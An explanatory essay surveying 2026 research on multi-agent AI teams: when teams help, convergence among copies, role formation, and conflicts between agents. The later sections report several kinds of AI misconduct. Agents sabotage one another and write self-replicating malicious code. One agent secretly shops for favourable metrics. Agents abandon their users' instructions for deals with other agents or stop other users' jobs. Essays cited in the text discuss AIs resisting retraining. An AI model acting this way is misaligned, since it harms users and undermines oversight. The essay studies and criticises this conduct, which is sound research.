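Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could already do more than about 45% of the tasks. Some limit like this has to exist, because a team can add almost nothing to an agent that succeeds 95% of the time, while the overhead of passing messages stays the same.

The figure of 45% is much less certain. It is the ratio of two coefficients in a statistical model, and one of them, the effect of adding agents, was indistinguishable from zero. The interaction behind the threshold was also no longer statistically significant once Kim and colleagues accounted for their data coming from only six benchmarks. There are exceptions both above and below the threshold. Decentralised teams beat single agents on the office tasks, even though single agents completed 62.9% of them, and centralised teams did a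 good deal worse than single agents on the command-line tasks, where single agents completed only 34.4%. Still, the threshold fitted 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and I would treat it as a rule of thumb.

Kim and colleagues also used the record of each run to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. By this measure, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. Teams failed whole tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent, so the larger figures don't show how much more often teams gave wrong answers. The gap between independent and centralised teams still makes sense, because independent teams had no vote or check to stop a mistake, while in centralised teams an orchestrator compared the agents' results before combining them. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for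 their other measures, error amplification did not significantly predict success.

Their full formula has 20 parameters and a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it explained about 37% of the variation in success among configurations held back from the fitting. A formula with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination added almost nothing. The full formula picked the best of the five designs for 87% of the held-back configurations, though these came from the same six benchmarks as the configurations used to fit it.

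The strongest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have overtaken them, so a single agent can probably now score well above 45% on many of these tasks.

### Building on each other's discoveries

Kim and colleagues mostly tested whether a team could divide a task. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether communication helps when a task has no obvious division. The agents were identical, with the same instructions and no leader or roles, and they shared a log of findings and failures. Each agent had to start with an approach that no other agent had claimed, and could adopt another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result.

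Park and colleagues compared each team with the best result from the same number of agents working alone, so parallel work by itself could not explain a difference. One test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Teams of five agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 8.0% of the games, against 2.2% for the best of five independent agents. Matching the team would take 33 independent agents, which would use 4.9 times as many tokens. In one game, all 64 attempts by single agents failed, while teams of five succeeded 65% of the time. However, the teams completed only four of the 25 games even once.

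Sharing work can help a lot when agents are quick at different steps. Suppose a task has two steps. Agent A would need one hour for the first and nine for the second, and agent B would need nine and then one. Alone, each takes ten hours. If A does the first step and passes its result to B, they finish in two. A team that shares work needs only one quick agent for each step, rather than a single agent that is quick at all of them. The example assumes that handing over work takes no time, which is rarely true.

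Something similar happened when teams of three agents wrote a program for packing irregular tiles into the smallest possible rectangle. One agent proposed favouring positions where a tile touches more of the tiles already placed, but its version was slow and hardly improved the score. Another rebuilt the method from its description in the log, without reading the code, and made it fast enough to try every orientation of each tile. The third extended the rule to also count contact with the rectangle's walls. The program scored 0.945, against 0.883 for the best of 60 single agents and 0.894 for the previous record. Park and colleagues ran 20 teams of three, so both sides had 60 agents.

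Their teams did badly when tokens or feedback were scarce. Five agents sharing one agent's token budget did worse than the one agent. On Terminal-Bench, pairs that communicated solved 60.7% of the tasks, and pairs that worked separately solved 62.4%, counting a task as solved if either agent got it right. The test was small, but scarce feedback is a plausible explanation. Agents can score a packing program at any time, while Terminal-Bench runs its official check only at the end. Without a reliable score along the way, agents can't tell whose partial solution to adopt, and may drop a good one for a worse one.

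### Do the agents need to be different?

The agents in Park and colleagues' teams all ran the same model. Singer and Garzino Demo, two philosophers at the University of Pennsylvania, think this loses most of the benefit of using a group. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026), they argue that deep breakthroughs will come from diverse groups of AIs rather than from one superintelligent model.

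They argue partly that different minds look for solutions in different places. They cite Lu Hong and Scott Page's theorem that a diverse group can outperform a group of the best individual problem-solvers if the problem is hard enough. When one member gets stuck, another with different methods may be able to continue. For example, Rosalind Franklin's X-ray data allowed James Watson and Francis Crick to work out the structure of DNA.

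Diverse groups also take longer to settle on an answer, which is useful when the early evidence is misleading. For decades, most researchers blamed peptic ulcers on stomach acid, and an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few people kept working on the bacterial theory, which turned out to be right. Singer and Garzino Demo add that a group can have both cautious and speculative members, but it is hard for one researcher or model to be both.

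Singer and Garzino Demo don't think that copies of one model with different instructions are enough. If a model's training left out some chemical interaction, a copy asked to criticise its work will probably have the same gap. Developers can vary agents by adding randomness or by prompting one to reason like an economist and another like a political theorist. But Singer and Garzino Demo expect the deepest differences to come from different training data or model designs.

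The weakest part of their argument is the claim that the overhead of this diversity is "often negligible" for AIs. AIs don't have personal conflicts, but in Kim and colleagues' tests teams needed between 58% and 515% more turns than a single agent. Adding a weaker model for variety can also easily make a team worse. Kim and colleagues tested 13 teams of mixed models on web research, and those with an orchestrator scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams of peers scored 2 points higher, largely because of their stronger member.

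Hong and Page's theorem also assumes that everyone in the group recognises a better solution when they see one. That was true of the packing problem, where identical agents did very well once they had to start from different approaches. So there is better evidence so far that different approaches help than that different models do. Singer and Garzino Demo could fairly reply that adding copies of a model won't remove its blind spots, and that an average benchmark score would seldom reveal them.

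### Forty-five agents looking for security flaws

Agents can also become different through the work they do. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. They all had the same prompt, shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent decided whether each flaw was real and new. The 45 agents were not told to specialise, but they built their own tools and came to concentrate on particular kinds of flaw.

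This team found 266 flaws using Claude Mythos Preview, while independent agents running the same model found 21. The team used more tokens, 27 million compared with 6.5 million, but it still found about ten flaws per million tokens, compared with about three for the independent agents.

The two groups also searched different areas. Anthropic pointed the independent agents at the core code of each project, while the team could look anywhere, and about half of the flaws it found were outside the core. Within the core code, the two groups found roughly the same number of flaws per token. The experiment therefore shows that agents free to choose where to look can find many more flaws, but not that talking to each other made them more efficient. A fairer test would give independent agents the same freedom.

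Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the team missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found. Anyone securing these projects would want to use both methods.

### Teams that hardly shared their work

When agents search for flaws, one agent's miss doesn't spoil another's search. Building software is harder because the parts have to fit together. Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours making a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. The games were bad whichever model the agents used. They ran too fast for humans to follow, and their interfaces were baffling.

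Anthropic tracked how many of the agents' proposed changes were accepted into the shared version of the game. Teams of 80 agents running the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes, respectively, but few were accepted. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but largely because each agent mostly kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 got its changes accepted while also working on shared files.

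Keeping to separate files is a reasonable way to avoid conflict, and human programmers do it too. But it loses much of the benefit of a team, because no agent improves another's work or, in the terms used for the packing problem, takes over where another is slow.

Anthropic also tried giving the agents roles, such as programmer, artistic director and play tester, and in another version made one agent chief executive. Neither made much difference. Tran and Kiela had a similar result on a much smaller scale. With 500 thinking tokens, teams with assigned roles such as "skeptic" and "fact extractor" averaged 36.5%, below the single agent's 39.0%. A role in a prompt changes what an agent pays attention to but doesn't give it knowledge or skill that the model lacked.

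### Four agents and a set of facts

In another of Anthropic's experiments, the agents had all the information they needed between them but failed to pool it. Four agents might, for example, be choosing between two job candidates. All four know the same few good things about the first candidate, and each also knows one good thing about the second that the others don't. Together, the facts favour the second candidate, but each agent begins with reasons to prefer the first.

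Groups of four discussed choices like this and then voted, 400 times for each model. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin, because the facts everyone knew favoured the wrong choice. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

The agents could have listed what they knew, but they either didn't mention the deciding facts or didn't press them once the group seemed to agree. Human groups often do the same in this kind of experiment. If all the relevant facts fit into one context, it is better to put them there.

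### A thousand agents and Fermat's Last Theorem

The largest of these teams worked on writing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. This task suits teams unusually well. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995, states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2.

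Anthropic first did this in September 2026, with dozens of agents and one researcher directing them. The work took 11 days and about six billion tokens. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, puts the result at 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what the others had done. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that records which statements depend on which. According to Anthropic, it also keeps a plain-language description of each theorem, so that agents can find and reuse existing results.

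Two months later, a team of 1,000 agents produced a proof in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me or a researcher in charge. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that the team used a third as many tokens as the first attempt and that its proof was one-seventh as long. One agent led and the other 999 helped. Each had its own virtual machine, and they used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work.

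The team had a good deal of help. Anthropic gave it a list of 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones towards it), the definitions they used, and a one-sentence sketch of the route. It also supplied 47 lemmas, or minor results, already proved in the September project. In the example of the 100-hour job, this is like starting with much of the ten hours of planning already done. The software also sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to continue.

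The database probably mattered as much as the number of agents, because it could handle many agents at once. If each agent had instead taken six minutes of the lead's time, one after another, coordination alone would have lasted 100 hours. Hardware was a limit too. When Anthropic tried running 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

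It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from having more agents, because the second team also ran a newer model, had the 47 lemmas and followed a route known to work. Martin doesn't compare it with a smaller team given the same help. But 1,000 agents working for 28.7 hours amount to more than three years of continuous work for one agent, so a single agent would almost certainly have taken far longer, even if most of the helpers were idle much of the time.

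### Do stronger models favour one agent or many?

For any given task, a stronger model usually makes a team less necessary. Working alone, Sonnet 4.6 completes under 1% of the ARC-AGI-3 games, which leaves a team plenty of room to help, but GPT-6 Astra now succeeds easily without a team. Kim and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they varied team size. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while peer teams running the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

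Stronger models are also better at working together in some respects. Mythos 5 pooled its facts far better than earlier models, and the newer models had many more of their changes accepted in the game experiment. However, Mythos Preview got its changes accepted by avoiding shared work, so general ability doesn't guarantee good teamwork.

For the 100-hour job, the best team size is the square root of the ratio of divisible work to the coordination time each agent adds. If a new model does the divisible work four times as fast, the best team shrinks from 30 agents to 15. If coordination also becomes four times as fast, the best size returns to 30. If people respond by giving the new model jobs a hundred times as long, it rises to 300.

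A single agent can now do many tasks that once needed a team, and developers save their largest teams for problems such as Fermat's Last Theorem and Navier–Stokes, which contain enough separate work for a thousand agents.

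## Do copies of one model stay alike or drift apart?

Agents running the same model have the same weights, so they start with the same knowledge, tendencies and blind spots. Whether they keep behaving alike, and whether they pursue the same goals, depends on what happens to them afterwards.

Copies of one model first diverge because of their contexts. Two instances with different instructions and notes will act differently, and even two with identical contexts can diverge a little, because a model usually picks each word partly at random. These differences disappear when the instance ends, unless the agent has a memory that carries its notes into later sessions. A role is a difference in context that someone writes on purpose. Further training makes a deeper difference because it changes the model's weights. A new version from the same developer can also behave differently from the old one.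 *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, a 2026 paper in which models played standard strategic games, found differences in cooperation between generations of models as well as between developers.

### How alike are the copies?

In an early version of the experiment in which agents built a fantasy game, Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at the same moment. Each could create and name a branch, a separate line of work on the shared code, and 18 of the 30 chose the name "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject matter, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent on a team to build something impressive, more than half made either a ray tracer, which draws images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself.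 Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could message each other throughout.

Matching behaviour can be wasteful when agents share a scarce resource. Anthropic also had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote small programs that tried the queue 30 times a second. That might have worked for one agent, but they all did it. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, about one in 20,000.

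Something similar happened in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, or "defecting", whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Anthropic's players, who could talk to each other, settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which badly reduced everyone's score.

These are striking examples from a few runs, so we can't tell from them how often copies coincide. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, since they will have different contexts and won't all be Claudes. Some of the likeness also came from the set-up. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which simulated a financial market, divides the causes of matching behaviour into what a family of models has in common, what the environment does to every agent, and what is particular to one agent. In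 that market, the main environmental cause was that all the agents began with the same portfolio, so they ran out of cash or stock at similar times and reacted similarly, whichever model they used. Anthropic's 30 agents also started at the same moment with nearly the same instructions, so identical weights may explain only part of the 18 matching names.

Using models from several developers would probably make the agents less alike, but some similarity would remain. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance.

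### Agreement among a thousand agents

Agents can also become alike by watching each other. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied this in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in Science Advances in 2026) by giving agents a choice with no right answer.

Half the agents in a group began with one option and half with the other. A program picked an agent at random, showed it a list of all the others with their current choices, and asked which option it wanted to support. The program repeated this until everyone agreed or each agent had had about ten turns. The agents had no memory of earlier turns. The prompt contained no instruction to agree, though it called the other agents "friends".

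All the agents in a group ran the same model, so they could have agreed just because they shared a preference for one option. Models strongly prefer "yes" to "no", for example. De Marzo and colleagues therefore named the options "k" and "z" and kept swapping the names at random, so any agreement had to come from the agents' responses to one another.

Let m be the share of the group supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second. The chance that an agent picks the first option was close to

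P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1, and β, the "majority force", measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. Suppose 60% of the group supports the first option, so m is 0.2. If β is 1, an agent picks that option about 60% of the time, and the majority stays roughly where it was. If β is 3, it does so 77% of the time, and the majority grows. If β is below 1, the group drifts back towards an even split.

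Even a growing majority may not become unanimous. When β is 2, an agent that sees everyone else agreeing will pick the other option about 1.8% of the time. A group of 50 then has about one dissenter at any moment, so it soon reaches full agreement by chance. A group of 1,000 has about 18 dissenters and almost never reaches it. Full agreement requires β above roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

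For most models, β also fell as the group grew, so each of these models had a maximum group size. The maximum was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, although De Marzo and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo only once at that size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried. More capable models generally had higher maximums.

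De Marzo and colleagues also ran a simulation that started with 150 agents running Llama 3 70B. Whenever a group failed to agree, they divided it by opinion and ran each part again. The parts eventually became small enough to reach agreement, including one of 25 agents. But the researchers imposed these splits rather than letting the agents choose whether to leave.

All these models date from 2023 and 2024. Itkin's *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeated the measurements with newer ones and found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, detected even narrow majorities perfectly at every size tested. GPT-4o's majority force fell as the list got longer, but the decline disappeared when Itkin put the totals in the prompt. The old limit therefore seems to have come from how accurately a model reads a long list. Itkin also counts DeepSeek's chat model as having no limit, because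 its majority force stays near 1.9. That is enough to sustain a majority in a group of any size, but under De Marzo and colleagues' stricter test, it produces full agreement only up to about 45 agents.

Picking the same letter is only a very limited form of unity. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, reports De Marzo's own cautious reading, which is that the experiment found one building block of cooperation and did not show that a group of agents could handle a complicated job. The agents had no goals that could conflict and nothing to lose by following the others.

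Some evidence suggests that the same pull operates when the choice matters. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) compared agents in groups with the same agents working alone, which separates the effect of talking from the effect of shared weights. The groups lost more variety of opinion and ended at more extreme positions instead of compromising. In 53 runs, every agent that took a position finished on the same side.

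*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents converged while writing code, choosing job candidates and reviewing scientific papers. In the hiring task, biased agents kept influencing the group long after the researchers had removed them, presumably because the other agents had absorbed their opinions. Making the agents' answers more random didn't prevent the convergence. Neither did mixing different models, so agents with different weights can still become alike through the information they exchange.

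### How copies come to do different jobs

By contrast, the 45 agents that searched for security flaws came to specialise, although they all had the same model and prompt. Other researchers have tried to find out what causes this.

The easiest way to make copies of one model behave differently is to assign them roles, but the effect depends on the prompt. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) removed the role instructions from teams solving hard mathematics problems. Every agent gave its own final answer in at most 12% of first rounds with roles and at least 84.6% after their removal, so without roles the planner and the others were all doing the same job. The comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, because the prompt without roles also asked every agent for its best current answer. The roles did not improve the team's first answer.

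Agents that choose their own roles may not keep them. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), teams of 64 agents used 5,010 different role names, 54% of which appeared only once. The agents invented new roles for each task instead of settling into fixed ones. By contrast, agents in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) quickly locked into a stable division of labour without a coordinator. The study's measure of lock-in levelled off at 0.972 for agents with the same skills and 0.985 for agents with complementary skills.

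Further training can turn temporary differences into permanent ones. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) gave each of seven agents its own adapter, a small set of extra weights, and trained them on Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans the river. Nobody assigned roles, but three agents ended up eating nearly 60 apples each, three cleaned and ate none, and one hardly moved. Agents can drift apart without dividing the work sensibly. In a cooking game, the same method produced one agent that did almost everything and another that waited 72% of the time.

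*Avalon-M1* (2026) produced specialised agents from a single set of weights by rewarding the model for the whole team's results and letting it decide which jobs to give its own instances. In software tasks, training cut the share of building jobs by 25.8 percentage points and raised the shares of leading and checking jobs by 11.5 and 13.5 points. The copies' weights stayed identical throughout, and the model learned to give them different contexts.

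### When do lasting roles appear?

*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) offers a theory of when roles will form in a population that starts out uniform. It is based on a game in which two agents meet and each decides whether to go or defer, like drivers at either end of a narrow bridge. If both go, each loses a point. If both defer, each gets three. If only one goes, it gets six and the other gets two. Selfish agents with no way to tell who should go will go half the time and average 2.5 points. With reliable roles, they would average four.

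Each agent in the theory has a record of its past choices, which gradually fades. When two agents meet, each gets a blurred view of how their records differ. The agent that has gone more often goes again, the other defers, and both choices enter the records. An agent that happened to go slightly more often at the start is therefore a little more likely to go next time. This small difference will either fade or feed on itself, and it feeds on itself when

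Λ = (2b/γ) × η × (1 − ρ)/σ × u > 1

Here b is how strongly new choices change the record, and γ is how fast the record fades, so the first factor measures how persistent an agent's identity is. The second, η, measures how well an agent uses what it sees. In the third factor, σ is the amount of blur and ρ is how similar the agents that meet tend to be. The last, u, is the strength of the convention that links a record to a role.

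Suppose b/γ is 2, σ is 2, ρ is 0 and u is 1. An agent that looks at the records once before deciding has an η of about 0.4, so Λ is 0.8 and differences fade. If it averages four looks instead, η doubles, Λ rises to 1.6 and roles form. If agents only meet others just like themselves, ρ is 1, so Λ is 0 and roles can't form however clever the agents are.

A subagent that loses its context after every task has almost no persistent identity, so the theory implies that such agents will keep starting out alike. It also implies that agents are much more likely to drift apart in a team whose members have names, long histories and a public log. This might explain why some teams settle into jobs while others invent new ones for every task, although neither of the two studies above tested the theory.

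A platform's operator controls several of these factors, including how long records last, who can see them and which agents meet. The variance of the agents' records could also warn the operator that Λ is approaching 1. It grows in proportion to 1/(1 − Λ), so it is twice its normal level when Λ is 0.5 and ten times when Λ is 0.9. The main uncertainty is whether language models behave like the agents in the theory, which follow a simple rule. A language model can read its own record and, if its instructions change, do the opposite of what it did before.

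### Does alike mean united?

Copies can behave identically and still work against each other, like the players who all defected. Whether they act as one party depends on each copy's goals, and perhaps on what each copy regards as itself.

Jan Kulveit's essay *The Pando Problem* lists several candidates for the "self" of an AI: the instance in one conversation, all the instances of one set of weights, or a family of models that keeps its name and character through many updates. The self could also be the character alone, since developers could probably train a different model to play Claude fairly well. If an AI tried to preserve itself, its behaviour would depend on which of these it identified with. An AI that identified with its instance would try to keep the conversation going. One that identified with its weights would accept the end of the conversation but might resist retraining, and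 one that identified with its model family might welcome a successor.

Kulveit asks readers to hold a toothpick in each hand and have the right hand fight the left. It is hard to make this a real fight because one brain plans both sides. Kulveit worries that safety schemes that set AIs against each other may fail in a similar way. But the hands can't surprise each other because they share information, while two copies of a model in separate contexts don't know each other's plans.

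Kulveit also gives an argument that doesn't depend on shared information. Suppose two copies play a prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets three points if both cooperate and one point if both defect, and a lone defector gets five. If a copy is certain that the other will reason exactly as it does, it can expect both to make the same choice. It should then cooperate, because three points are better than one. Similar AIs might coordinate this way without communicating.

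Anthropic's players were similar enough to defect simultaneously, but this similarity did not lead them to cooperate. Perhaps they would have done better if they had known for certain that they were playing copies. In another Anthropic experiment, three instances of one model had incompatible programming tasks and began to sabotage each other. At least in these tests, each copy followed the instructions in its own context despite having the same weights as the others.

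An AI's view of what it is may also depend on context. *incoherent ai identities can also be stable* describes experiments in which models received an identity in their instructions and then rated offers to switch to another. Models could consistently prefer the identity they had been given, even when it contradicted itself and the alternatives made sense. The effect was weaker but still present in more capable models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. If a few lines of text can determine what an AI identifies with, a developer can't assume that every copy will identify with its weights.

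Training could create a stronger bond. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* distinguishes sharing weights from sharing a context or a reward. If two instances solve separate parts of a mathematics problem and are both rewarded only when the whole solution is right, training favours whatever helps the pair. Claude and GPT could also be trained this way, sharing a reward despite having different weights. On this view, *Avalon-M1* is better evidence of how copies might become united than the 18 matching branch names are, because its training rewarded the team.

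### Would copies sacrifice themselves for their lineage?

The strongest argument that copies would stay united predates language models. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", which are groups of related emulations (software copies of human brains) whose members are willing to die for the group's shared aims.

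Much of the advantage comes from being able to delete workers freely. An employer could save an emulation at its most rested and alert, start a copy for each short job, and delete it afterwards. Shulman thinks this could multiply productivity several times. The employer could also try different ways of teaching thousands or millions of copies, then delete all but the best. A member of a superorganism would consent to being deleted, whereas an emulation that cared about its own survival would try to escape.

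Copying would also make workers easier to trust. An employer could test one saved emulation exhaustively and then rely on every fresh copy having the same loyalties. Experience might change a copy's values, so copies would agree to be deleted before that happened.

Shulman expects emulations to multiply until their wages barely cover the cost of the computers they run on. A lineage that was even modestly more productive could then outbid all the others for computing power. Superorganisms might also win wars because they could accept heavier losses. Shulman imagines a first strike that would destroy the enemy but lead to retaliation killing 90% of the attacker's own population. Individuals who cared about themselves would find that appalling, but a superorganism could replace the dead with new copies and might regard the deaths as no worse than the deletions on an ordinary day.

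The emulations needn't start out so selfless. An emulation that creates two others and cares equally about both will want them to care about each other, so it has a reason to train them that way. Shulman also notes that more than a third of the philosophers in a 2009 survey accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives being destroyed and rebuilt elsewhere as an exact copy. An emulation that holds this view may not much mind being deleted if a recent copy remains.

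Shulman extended the argument to AI programs in general in a talk at Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010). Part of that argument already describes how companies use language models. They start a fresh instance from the same saved weights for each task and end it afterwards, whether or not the instance would be willing to sacrifice itself.

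The part about shared aims fits language models less well. Every copy of an emulation would have the same person's memories and loyalties, but two copies of a language model working for the rival haulage companies have opposed goals from the start. Deleting them after an hour would keep their values from drifting, but it wouldn't remove that opposition. Any sacrifices these copies made would be for the company that gave them their instructions.

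Competition may also have a different effect from the one Shulman expected. In Shulman's market, a lineage survives by earning enough to pay for its computers. Today customers pay the developer, and a haulage company is unlikely to rent an agent that does favours for the copies its rival rents. The market therefore rewards copies that are loyal to whoever instructs them.

This pressure is much weaker inside a single company that uses many copies for its own research. These copies often share an employer, a broad task and a reward that depends on the team's result, so training could teach them to value the group or the lineage. That would be a problem for the rival haulage companies if they rented the model, because its loyalty to other copies would be in the weights before either company wrote a prompt.

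## What happens when agents have different goals?

When copies of one model have opposing goals, those goals usually come from their users, as with the two haulage companies' agents. Users can set these goals without retraining the model, because developers have already trained it to follow its user's instructions. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, point out that most systems are designed to satisfy a single dominant user. An agent designed this way has had little practice at weighing one person's wishes against another's.

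Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, which tests whether agents act in their users' interests, uses an extreme case of opposed goals. Two agents have to agree on a meeting time, and each has a score between 0 and 1 for every slot. The second agent's scores are the reverse of the first's, so the best time for one user is the worst for the other. Both users may still be willing to accept some of the same slots, which negotiators call the zone of possible agreement. Agents behave very differently when they can't find one.

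### Three agents rewriting one program

Anthropic saw instances of the same model sabotage each other in an experiment where they had almost nothing to agree on. Three instances each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language, for example Rust, Go and TypeScript. None knew at the start that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for four hours each time, after seeing similar behaviour in real use.

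Whichever model they ran on, the agents soon interpreted each other's changes as deliberate obstruction and responded with sabotage. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out of the machine and disguised their own code so the others wouldn't remove it. Some wrote malicious code that copied itself.

Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The rest were never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or were never settled.

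In many of the truces, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to decide. An agent running Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and that it had itself "behaved badly".

The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended, so it counts as truces some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview in which one agent first won by force and then reversed what it had done. Anthropic warns that more capable models can use force sooner and aren't necessarily better at settling conflicts. A reader's commentary, *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, reads Anthropic's chart as placing Sonnet 5 second for truces, and concludes that the ability to reach one doesn't simply rise with intelligence.

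### When the agents settle it themselves

In several runs, agents running Mythos 5 held a contest to see which language made the program perform best. The Rust agent expected to win and looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust. It also reminded itself not to be caught "metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, handed over the program and stopped following their users' instructions.

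This was better than four hours of sabotage, and no outcome could have given all three users what they asked for. But the users never agreed to choose a language by performance. One of them might have asked for Go because everyone on their staff knows it, and would now have a fast program that nobody there can maintain. The agents could have stopped and asked the users, as agents in other runs did.

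The contest also merged the agents' goals without involving the people who had set them. The losing agents treated a deal with other agents as more binding than an instruction from their own user. This does little harm when all that's at stake is a program someone can restore from a backup, but if the two haulage companies' agents settled the supermarket contract between themselves this way, the losing company would have good reason to be angry.

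The contests ended the conflict without serving the users. They count as truces under Anthropic's definition because every agent accepted the result. It would be more informative to count them separately from the runs in which the agents asked a person to decide.

### One agent for everyone, or one for each user

Most conflicts between users are milder than this and leave room for compromise. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied people who each want something reasonable from a resource that can't satisfy everybody. Some products already create this situation. The paper mentions that DoorDash, a food delivery company, lets several people's agents add to one group order.

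Paliskara and colleagues built 77 scenarios in four environments and tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In one version of each scenario, a single agent served all the users. In another, each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. In a third, the separate agents could not send messages. They are releasing 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench.

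The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 first and Claude Sonnet 5 second. The separate agents in it could send messages.

| Environment | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a token budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Programmers sharing a release queue | Value of accepted changes, as a share of the best possible | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
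| Patients sharing a clinic's calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3%, 74.2% | 70.5%, 65.3% |
| Friends sharing an order or booking | One user's special request honoured | About twice the rate of separate agents | About half the rate of a single agent |

The loss was largest where the users shared a budget. In one scenario, four researchers had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens, but their shared budget was 100 million. Often nobody decided which jobs to leave out. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Without messages, teams reached 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

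Agents running the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank another user's job without the agreement of that user's agent an average of four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did this about once every two runs, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, presumably because it freed tokens for more valuable jobs. A group score can therefore reward an agent for actions that another agent's user would object to.

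Adding a leader, an agent with no jobs of its own that told the others what to do first, solved much of the problem and improved results for teams of every size. When the leader was also told to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users outperformed the single agent, though the largest teams did not.

In the release queue, four programmers each wanted a correction accepted before a deadline, but there wasn't time to test all four corrections. Teams again ignored the corrections' relative value. The result rose to 97% for both models when every agent was told the release manager's order of priority and a leader dropped the lowest-ranked correction. Opus 5 agents did about as well with the shared priorities alone.

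At the clinic, every appointment was taken, so staff could fit in an urgent patient only by moving a routine one. Opus 5 agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead, and Sonnet 5 agents often suggested a waiting list or another alternative. Messaging did not reliably help. Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0% of the time without it and 69.5% of the time with it. Both groups could read shared notes about the patients.

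The remedy at the clinic was a set of firm rules requiring agents to book a visit for the same day, act on information about a patient even if it came from another caller, and finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3% with Opus 5 and 91.8% with Sonnet 5. Both rates are well above those of the single agents in the table, but the single agents worked without the extra rules.

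The group orders failed for a simpler reason. A user might ask for just a side dish, or offer to pay more than an equal share of the rent. That user's agent nearly always passed this on, but in a third to a half of cases the agent placing the order had not yet received the message. Blocking the order until that agent had read its messages fixed 73% of failed Opus 5 runs, while simply rerunning them fixed 46%. Having a leader place the order was hardly better than rerunning.

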